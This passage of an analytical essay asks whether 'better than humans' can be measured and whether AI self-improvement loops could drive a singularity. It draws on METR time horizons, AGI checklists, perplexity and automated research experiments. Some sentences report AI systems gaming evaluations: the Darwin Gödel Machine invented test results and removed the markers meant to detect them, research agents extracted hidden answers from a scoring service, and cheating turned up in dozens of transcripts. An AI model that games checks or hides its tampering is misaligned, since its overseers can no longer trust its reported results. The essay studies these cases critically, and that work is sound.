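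Recent defenders of the singularity hypothesis have responded by claiming less. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that recursive self-improvement could still quickly change the abilities of large AI models enough to matter for safety. The paper behind *rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying, has better arguments for it, and faces weaker objections. It also defends the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth should occur.

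This retreat is reasonable, but the weak version does not imply that machines will be as far above us as we are above mice, and few of its defenders could use Good's argument to call it inevitable. It is much harder to refute, though. Suppose AI systems speed up AI research fivefold for three years, after which the easy improvements run out. In those three years, laboratories would have made as much progress as they would have made in fifteen at the old pace, and many governments take longer than three years to pass and enforce a law.

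## Whether "better than humans" can be defined and tested

The dispute over diminishing returns repeatedly raises the question of which units to use. Between 1971 and 2014, Bostrom's recalcitrance fell if progress is counted in transistors and rose if it is counted in doublings, and nothing about chips determines which to count. A usable definition of "better than humans" would have to establish which machine is ahead of which people and, for arguments about pace, by how much. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and people and machines have taken some of the tests based on them.

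### Programming ability in place of intelligence

Chalmers gives formal conditions for his own repair, which replaces intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity G and a capacity H that we care about. Take programming ability as G. Every system gets a positive number for it, and a better programmer always gets a higher number. Every system also gets a number G′, which is the programming ability of the best programmer it could build. G amplifies itself, starting from people, if:

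1. people can build a better programmer than themselves, and
2. in the series of machines that follows, a system that is better than another by some ratio can also build something better by at least that ratio.

Suppose people score 100 and the best machine they can build scores 120. That machine is 1.2 times as good as we are, so the condition requires that it be able to build one at least 1.2 times as good as itself, which means a score of 144. The next machine can build one that scores 173, and the 26th in the series passes 10,000, a hundred times the human score. If the first machine could only build one that scores 130, it would still have improved on itself, but the condition would not be met and the argument would fail.

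The condition on H is much weaker. For any level of H we name, some level of G must guarantee it. If H is the ability to find mathematical proofs, a programmer who is twice as good need not be twice as good at finding proofs. Good enough programmers only have to reach whatever level of proof-finding we name. Using a logarithmic scale does not affect this condition.

But switching to a logarithmic scale can break the condition on G, even though the programmers' abilities haven't changed. The base-10 logarithms of 100, 120 and 144 are 2, 2.079 and 2.158. On this scale the first machine is only 1.040 times as good as we are, so it would have to build one that scores 2.161, but the one it builds scores 2.158.

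Chalmers therefore specifies precisely which abilities matter and how they must be related, but he still needs a unit for measuring programming ability. He also needs a way to measure G′, which may be harder because G′ concerns what a system could build by itself, and people have helped build every AI system so far.

### Averaging over every possible world

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the opposite approach and kept the single number. They wanted a definition of machine intelligence that was formal, objective and usable as a practical test. Their informal idea is that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

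Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- ν is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, ν) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which always lies between 0 and 1.
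- K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence, which also lies between 0 and 1.

The factor 2^(−K(ν)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. Hutter had earlier described an ideal agent called AIXI, which uses the same weights and chooses its actions to maximize expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it.

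The formula's weights come from mathematics, but they depend on the length of the shortest program, which varies with the programming language, or formally with the universal Turing machine chosen as the reference. The formula therefore doesn't fully answer the objection that any overall score depends on how one weights the tasks. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two. When predicting a sequence, this adds only a limited number of mistakes. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for an agent that acts, the choice of language can drastically change its score.

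Their simplest example is an environment in which the first action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, or to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less, so even an endless run of them adds up to no more than 1. If the measure uses a language in which this environment is so simple that it gets 99.9 percent of the total weight, every agent that happens to start with the right action has an intelligence above 0.999, and every other agent has one below 0.001. If AIXI, built for a normal language, starts with the wrong action, it scores close to the minimum.

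A similar construction works in reverse. For any policy that a computer can carry out, Leike and Hutter can find a language in which an environment that punishes every departure from that policy is very simple. The policy then scores almost the maximum, even if it is to do nothing. Hutter co-invented the measure, and he and Leike concluded that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

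One can object that nobody would choose such a language, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. They considered requiring that a short program translate between the chosen language and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. Markus Müller had earlier looked for the languages that are easiest to imitate in other languages, and proved that this method gives no answer.

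Another of their theorems shows that no agent does at least as well as another in all computable environments and better in some. This rules out the usual way around the weighting problem, which is to find a machine that is ahead at every task. Any two agents that behave differently must at some point choose different actions after seeing the same things. Some computable environment leads them to that point, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. A machine can therefore be "better at everything" only on a restricted list of tasks, which people have to draw up.

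*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses, to justify the weights. This seems right for comparing machines with people. Simplicity is a poor guide to which abilities matter, though it may be a good guide to what to believe. Curing a disease, for example, is a very complicated environment, while guessing a constant sequence is a simple one.

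The measure also falls short as a practical test because nobody can compute it exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that its value can only be approached in the limit, so they used an approximation. The measure still gives a clear account of what an average over tasks involves.

### Percentiles and checklists

Bostrom defines superintelligence without listing the domains in which it must exceed people. Later definitions are attempts to list those domains or to specify what exceeding people means in each one.

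*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates depth, or how well a system does a task, from breadth, or how many kinds of task it can do, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains. Depth is measured as a percentile of skilled adults. A competent system reaches the 50th percentile, an expert one the 90th and a virtuoso the 99th, while a superhuman one outperforms everyone. Percentiles require no unit of ability because they use only the rank order of people and machines. They therefore can't show how far a machine exceeds the best human. A machine slightly better than the best mathematician and one a thousand times better both outperform 100 percent of people. The framework can therefore be used to identify something like Chalmers's AI+, but not to distinguish it from AI++.

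*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper scores AI on ten equally weighted domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' best-supported model of human mental abilities.

| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
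|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (percent) | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the individual scores are more informative. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can make up for having no lasting memory with points for speed, and questions whether such a system could count as generally intelligent. Because the ten scores have equal weights, GPT-5 could have reached 90 percent without learning to remember anything from one session to the next. Multiplying the scores instead of adding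 them would have given it a total of zero.

Still, a fixed list is better than arguing about the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of AGI and rates this one highly for breadth, because psychologists had already settled the ten domains and a system cannot pass by excelling in a convenient few. It also notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether performing when prompted is enough. This matters a great deal for Good's loop, because a system that can answer any question an educated adult could answer may still be unable to run a research project for three months.

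The scale also measures only parity with humans. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics mean it did as well as tests for an educated adult can measure, and a machine that proves theorems no person can prove would get the same 10 points. This cap makes sense if the aim is to stop brilliance in one domain from hiding failure in another. But a score of 100 percent would show only that a machine had matched a well-educated adult. Most such adults don't design AI systems, so the score wouldn't show that the machine could.

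### What winning a game shows

Another weakness of checklists is that a machine may have seen similar questions in training. Tests of novel problems are meant to avoid this. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent.

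That seemingly clear difference between people and machines lasted about eight months. In November 2026 the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

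A setup here is the software that passes the state of the game to a model and carries out its moves. Changing the setup moved Astra's score by almost 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two companies' models. Someone who asks whether "the model" has caught up with people has to decide how much of this software counts as part of the model. The better score is probably more relevant in practice, because users will run the model with whatever setup works best. The standard setup is a fairer test of the claim that a model can handle anything new without help.

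In either case, the result shows that an ability that had seemed distinctively human in March no longer separated people from machines by the end of the year. It doesn't show how far machines could surpass people, because scores can't go above 100 percent.

Go has no such ceiling, and for years it was the clearest case of machines surpassing people. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo treated as safe, and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. People can learn the trick, and an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, used it to win 14 games out of 15.

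"Better than humans" can refer to average or worst-case performance, and KataGo is better only on average. It is far better than humans against opponents who play in the usual way, but worse than an amateur against an opponent who knows its blind spot. Suppose it wins 99.9 percent of ordinary games and 3 percent of games against people who exploit the blind spot. It will still win most of its games until more than half of its opponents exploit it, so its average win rate could hide the weakness for a long time.

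It is easy to measure whether a machine is better than humans on average by having it play many games. It is much harder to establish that it is better even in the worst case, because a failed search for a weakness doesn't prove that there is none. KataGo, a Go program, had played millions of games before anybody found one of its weaknesses.

Whether a machine must beat humans reliably or only on average depends on the work. A machine that designs chips or training methods can fail often and still be useful, provided somebody or something can recognize the failures, because the laboratory keeps only the designs that work. Good's loop could therefore run on average superiority, or even on occasional brilliance. But a record of wins in ordinary conditions would be poor evidence that machines would defeat any human attempt to stop them, because people would then be looking for weaknesses, as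 Pelrine was.

### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures them in hours, which gives programming ability the kind of unit that Chalmers's G lacks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon, which METR works out as follows:

1. People with the relevant expertise carry out software and research tasks, and METR records how long they take.
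2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The length at which the curve passes 50 percent is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon means the agent succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the agent itself may finish in minutes.

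| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) is the source for the figures up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a report on METR's November 2026 update. An increase from 30 seconds to a 40-hour week is about twelve doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months, perhaps down to four in 2024. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

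No other measure relates so plainly to work that people get paid for, but a figure in hours can look more precise than it is. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its collection contained relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that measuring them is becoming harder.

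Length is only part of what makes a task hard for a machine. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the model had been equally likely to slip in every hour of work, its 80 percent horizon would have been about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or 93 minutes. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that the model failed at a fair number of short tasks while completing some long ones.

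In the same simple model of slips, an agent's time horizon can double without its ability doubling. An agent that makes a fatal slip on average once every hundred hours has a 50 percent horizon of about 69 hours. Halving the rate of slips doubles the horizon, and an agent that learned to notice and repair all its slips would have an infinite one. It would be extremely reliable, but its ideas might be no better than before. A time horizon that rose to infinity would therefore not by itself be a singularity.

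Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, generalizes this worry. To tell whether AI is improving exponentially, one needs a scale on which each extra unit always represents the same increase in ability. Lewis holds that no measure of AI capability has this property, and that each may stretch some differences in ability and shrink others. METR's scale has equal units, but they are hours of job length, and nobody knows how ability is related to length.

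Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Lee points out that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree about whether it went well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice than METR's curve suggests.

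In its November update, METR tried to meet this objection by adding open-ended tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes these tasks, drawing on an account in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are directly relevant to AI research, because researchers have to choose what to test and judge whether arguments hold up. A model can thus have a time horizon of a week on software tasks and still be worse than METR's staff at designing tests of AI.

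Finally, the scale has no mark for human level. METR places each task by how long it takes people, so the scale can't include problems that no person could ever solve. A longer horizon therefore shows that a machine can take over more of our work. Time horizons are a good measure of how close machines are to replacing researchers, which Good's loop requires to start, but they don't measure the distance between AI+ and AI++.

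### Predicting the next word

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which might work as a measure beyond the human range. He also proposed using it, with other measurements, to set common limits on development.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The log-perplexity is the average, over the whole text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would score 0. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, which with the usual natural logarithms means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent.

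Pachocki argues that this one number has fallen steadily while quite different abilities appeared. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. An OpenAI model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, only ten percentage points less than the 47 percent given by the model that produced the mathematical results. A model in the range that worries Pachocki would give it 50 or 51 percent.

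The figures refer to OpenAI's internal code, not to text in general, and people can't usefully be placed on the same scale. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models beat people at guessing the next token. By that standard, machines surpassed us before ChatGPT existed, without any of the consequences associated with a singularity. Perplexity can therefore rank models made in similar ways, but "exceeding people by so much" has to be defined another way.

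Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task we care about, and it leaves out what a model gains from reasoning step by step before it answers. It also has an unknown floor, because some of any text is unpredictable, and measurements of the distance between models depend on where that floor is. If it is at 0.65, the avoidable error fell by a factor of three between GPT-3.5 and the mathematical model, but if it is at 0.5, the error fell by less than half.

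Microsoft soon showed that comparison is possible when companies cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, using the same method of splitting text into tokens, and got 0.819, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores in OpenAI's figures, although they came out almost three years apart. In the same period, the horizon on METR's scale grew ninetyfold, from 4 minutes to 6 hours, an increase that the perplexity scores barely reflect.

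This is because companies train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for successful answers and actions, and accounts for much of its skill in science and programming. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the main point of his 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and also published his company's own figures. He calls pretraining loss (log-perplexity) an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

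IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark-based measure of what finished models can do:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
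| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses but are 22 points apart in capability. A loss limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models also have nearly equal losses, but their capability index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan adds that limiting loss would make it a worse measure, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. A company that had reached the permitted loss could turn to reinforcement learning instead, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score in ways nobody intended. He would combine benchmarks of finished models with several other checks.

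Kaplan seems right that perplexity alone cannot measure how capable a model is. But his figures do not refute Pachocki's narrower claim that better pretraining brings new abilities nobody had thought to test for, and a benchmark can only detect the abilities its designers had in mind. The capability index is also limited, if Lewis is right, because it ranks o3 above GPT-4.5 by 12 points and o1 above GPT-4o by 15.5, yet nobody can say that the second gap is larger.

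### The comparison that the loop needs

A claim that a machine surpasses people can be tested when it names the task, the people and the conditions. Anyone can check whether a Go program beats professionals in ordinary play, or whether a model succeeds half the time at programming tasks that take an expert a week. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that no agent surpasses people at every possible task. Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" is broader than a single task but doesn't require success at every possible one. Once people agree on a list of domains, they can check whether a machine is ahead in nearly all of them, but there is still no scale for judging whether it is "far" ahead.

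A machine could start Good's loop even if it were very bad at unrelated tasks such as baseball and philosophy. It has to be better at building AI than the people and tools of an AI laboratory, and its successors have to surpass it at the same work by enough to keep the process going. In Chalmers's terms, the quantity to measure is G′, what a system can build, but every test described so far measures something more like G, what a system can do.

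Researchers could test G′ directly, at least in principle, by giving an AI system a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed period to build a successor without human help. A human laboratory without AI would get the same resources as a comparison. The successor would then build the next system under the same conditions, and researchers would measure each system's time horizon on tasks that none of them had seen. If a system with a 40-hour horizon built one with a 60-hour horizon, which then built one with a 75-hour horizon, each successor would have improved on its maker. But the ratio between successive horizons would have dropped from 1.5 to 1.25, so Chalmers's condition would have failed on this scale.

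The ordinary record of progress is a poor substitute for the experiment because conditions keep changing. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell steeply in 2026, for example, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. A company could learn something about whether gains shrink by running one or two rounds of the experiment on a small scale, but that would not show what happens in the tenth round. Running it long enough to settle the question would mean carrying out the recursive self-improvement without human oversight that Kaplan says we must avoid.

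## Whether skill at particular tasks becomes general superiority

A machine could keep building successors that improve on it at only a few things. Chess programs improved for decades without becoming good at anything else. Self-improvement might stay narrow in the same way, because skill at a task may not make a machine better at improving itself, and an ability that does improve itself may not improve the machine's other abilities.

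### Learning a task and learning to learn

Walsh considers the first reason one of the strongest arguments against a singularity and calls it the meta-intelligence argument. He thinks proponents confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence. A program that learns to understand text or prove mathematical identities gets better at those tasks, but its learning algorithm does not improve. His example is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. By 2016 it had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, largely through more data and bigger networks. Recognizing speech better did not improve deep learning itself, and people made every advance in the algorithms.

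He sees the same pattern in people, who find it much easier to improve at a particular task than to improve at learning in general. Raw scores on IQ tests have risen slowly over the past century (the Flynn effect), but raising your own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago. This comparison is weaker than the one with speech recognition, because a system with access to its own training code can rewrite that code, and people have no equivalent ability.

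Walsh directs the argument at Chalmers's claim that once people have produced AI by machine learning, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm". But "we" means people, so this step does not require the AI to improve itself. The objection applies to the later step, when machines do the designing, and its strength depends on whether a machine can design AI. The speech recognizers of 2016 could not write code. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that by July 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. Doing a task and improving AI are still different skills, as Walsh says, but they now overlap a good deal.

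### When one ability takes off alone

Chalmers sums up his argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Some ability must be able to amplify itself, other abilities we care about must rise with it, and the systems must use the abilities they have. Diminishing returns could stop the self-amplification, and defeaters could keep systems from using their abilities. The correlation obstacle is that programming ability might explode without improving the abilities to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. Machines would then write excellent software very quickly but be no better than us at negotiating a treaty.

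He replies that the link between abilities can be looser. For example, a brilliant programmer that is hopeless at science might still write a program that is good at science. He says it is an open question how much abilities correlate, but suspects they will correlate enough to make an explosion interesting.

Chalmers's reply works well for abilities that come with a test, but much less well for others. To build a better negotiator, the programmer needs some way to tell which of two candidate programs negotiates better, and skill at programming does not provide one. The rules of chess determine which program wins a game, but a treaty may take ten years to succeed or fail, and nobody can repeat the negotiation with a different negotiator.

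### Loops that people have built

Researchers have built several systems that improve something round after round. People set the goal in all of the following cases.

| Loop | What improved | What scored it | Where the gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | play at one board game | the rules of the game | nowhere, since each game needed its own network |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | programs for set problems | evaluation code written by people | to the training of the next Gemini models, slightly |
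| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | a coding agent's own code | programming benchmarks | to other language models and programming languages |
| Claude agents (April 2026) | ways to train a model with a weaker one as teacher | a score computed from hidden answers | to mathematics, partly to code, not to a production model |
| Claude agents (August 2026) | ways to reduce misbehaviour in models | public safety benchmarks | to withheld tests and larger models |

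DeepMind's AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, Go or shogi and began by playing random moves. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations found better ones. The network then learned to imitate the search, which made the next search better still. After four hours of training at chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero did improve in a loop, with each better network helping to train the next. But it closely fits Walsh's distinction, because the learning algorithm did not change and the network that had mastered chess could not play Go.

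AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini language models to improve programs. The models propose changes to a program, evaluation code runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best known method, from 1969, took 49. It also sped up code used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. An AI system thus helped to produce its own successors, but the effect was small. Halving the training time would take 69 successive 1 percent cuts.

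The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, comes closest to what Walsh thought was missing. It is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to return to. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine had to prove that a change to its code was an improvement before making it, but the newer system instead tests each new version on programming problems. Its success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on one benchmark and from 14 to 31 percent on another.

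Because the agent consists of code, getting better at coding plausibly makes it better at editing itself. But the language model inside the agent never changed, and neither did the procedure for choosing which version to edit next. The system also invented results for tests it had never run, and when its developers asked it to stop, one version removed the markers they used to detect the invented results.

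El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that even in self-play and evolutionary search, people define the space of possible solutions, how new candidates arise and how success is measured. He concludes that these loops are closer to ordinary optimization than to Good's open-ended redesign. He is right about the measure of success, but his claim about new candidates is too strong for AlphaEvolve, where a language model generates changes that nobody specified in advance.

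### The 97 percent experiment

The best-documented case of AI agents doing AI research comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise machines more capable than themselves.

The researchers had two small Chinese models, one with about eight times as many parameters as the other, predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They scored each method by how much of the gap between teacher and student it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. If the teacher were right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent with correct answers, a score of 0.23 would correspond to 64.6 percent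 and a score of 0.97 to 79.4 percent.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing the results on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents worked a combined 800 hours at about $22 an hour, which cost about $18,000. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh as many. That difference matters, but being able to buy so many extra hours of work at that price is also an advantage of machines.

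In the technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the agents succeeded in many directions the team had expected to fail. Most of the ideas were simple, and a few were strange. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the strong model internally groups similar examples.

Three features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the 97 percent result. First, people chose the problem because it has a single objective score, which Anthropic says makes it unusually suitable for automation. Second, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. Third, the agents could submit answers for scoring as often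 as they liked, so they could select whatever happened to do well on that particular test.

The methods produced smaller gains outside the setting where the agents developed them. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human result. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production infrastructure, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list it with a score of 0.78, so the result may be weak evidence about the agents' best ideas. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method poorly, and they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models at hand.

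In a follow-up that August, Anthropic reported much better transfer. Claude agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the six researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

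In the result most relevant to Walsh's argument, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker system can improve a stronger one. This supports Walsh's view that doing a task and improving the system that does it are different abilities, but it also makes that view less reassuring. If the abilities are separate, a machine might become good at improving AI before it surpasses people at much else.

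Still, this was not a loop of self-improvement, because Opus 4.8 became safer but not better at research. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training. The agents stayed close to the published literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used a single known technique, which they refined over many attempts.

### Why a reliable check matters so much

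Automatic checking makes up for poor judgement. Suppose that only one in a hundred of a system's ideas is good, a rate that would be too low for a human researcher. If a computer can test every idea without error and with little computation, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and the system can discard the failures.

Suppose the check accepts every good idea but also passes 5 percent of the bad ones. About 3 of the 300 ideas will be good, and about 15 bad ones will pass with them. Five in six of the accepted ideas are worthless, and the next round builds on them. Generating more ideas does not help, because the number of bad ideas that pass grows along with the number of good ones. A loop therefore needs a much more accurate test than a human team needs when it tries ten ideas and thinks hard about each.

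A flawed test also becomes less reliable when the systems taking it are capable, because they search for whatever raises the score. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden answers by submitting predictions to the scoring service, changing one, and resubmitting to see whether the score rose. On the coding problems, agents were supposed to learn from the weak teacher's opinion of each program, but they ran the programs instead. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified such entries, but they had not predicted these tricks. In the August study, Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

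Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 reply to the AI 2027 forecast of runaway progress, is sceptical that skill at particular tasks becomes general superiority. The systems that have exceeded people by the most, such as AlphaGo, trained in closed environments that contained only the game, but AI research is not closed in this way. Some parts of it have a clear score, such as reducing a model's errors in predicting text, but the post argues that these parts were not holding progress back. It gives the example of a small set of artificial instructions that its author's team added to a model's training, which unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics. The team found this by luck, and no score would have led anyone to it.

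Anthropic suggests that volume might replace research taste, a feeling for which ideas will work. If experiments are cheap enough, agents can also try unpromising directions and make lucky discoveries. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. That seems right, but designing evaluations still takes judgement, because somebody has to decide what to measure.

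### What agents can do inside a laboratory

Success rates from real work are less clear-cut. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish tasks without help. A Russian news report on it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds the figures for technical questions and building environments.

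| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| monitoring training runs | 79% |
| answering technical questions | 72% |
| launching training runs | 35% |
| building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

Agents do worst on code for serving models, even though anyone can measure whether it runs correctly and fast. By contrast, Shivam reports that Claude Mythos Preview sped up training code by an average of about 52 times on an internal Anthropic test, against about four times for a skilled person. A likely explanation is that the test isolates the problem and supplies a score, whereas serving code has to fit into a huge existing system where much can go wrong that no test covers. If so, it is not enough that a task can be checked in principle, because someone must also have built the check.

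Building environments for training and evaluation largely means building such checks, and agents succeed at it 29 percent of the time. Similarly, METR found that its staff considered none of the models' newly designed tests useful. If a small project consists of building an environment, launching a training run and monitoring it, and success at each step is independent, an agent would complete all three unaided about 8 percent of the time.

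Another weakness of the figures, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices may have changed as the agents improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports similarly uneven results across broader categories, with agents succeeding at 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis tasks and 43 percent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

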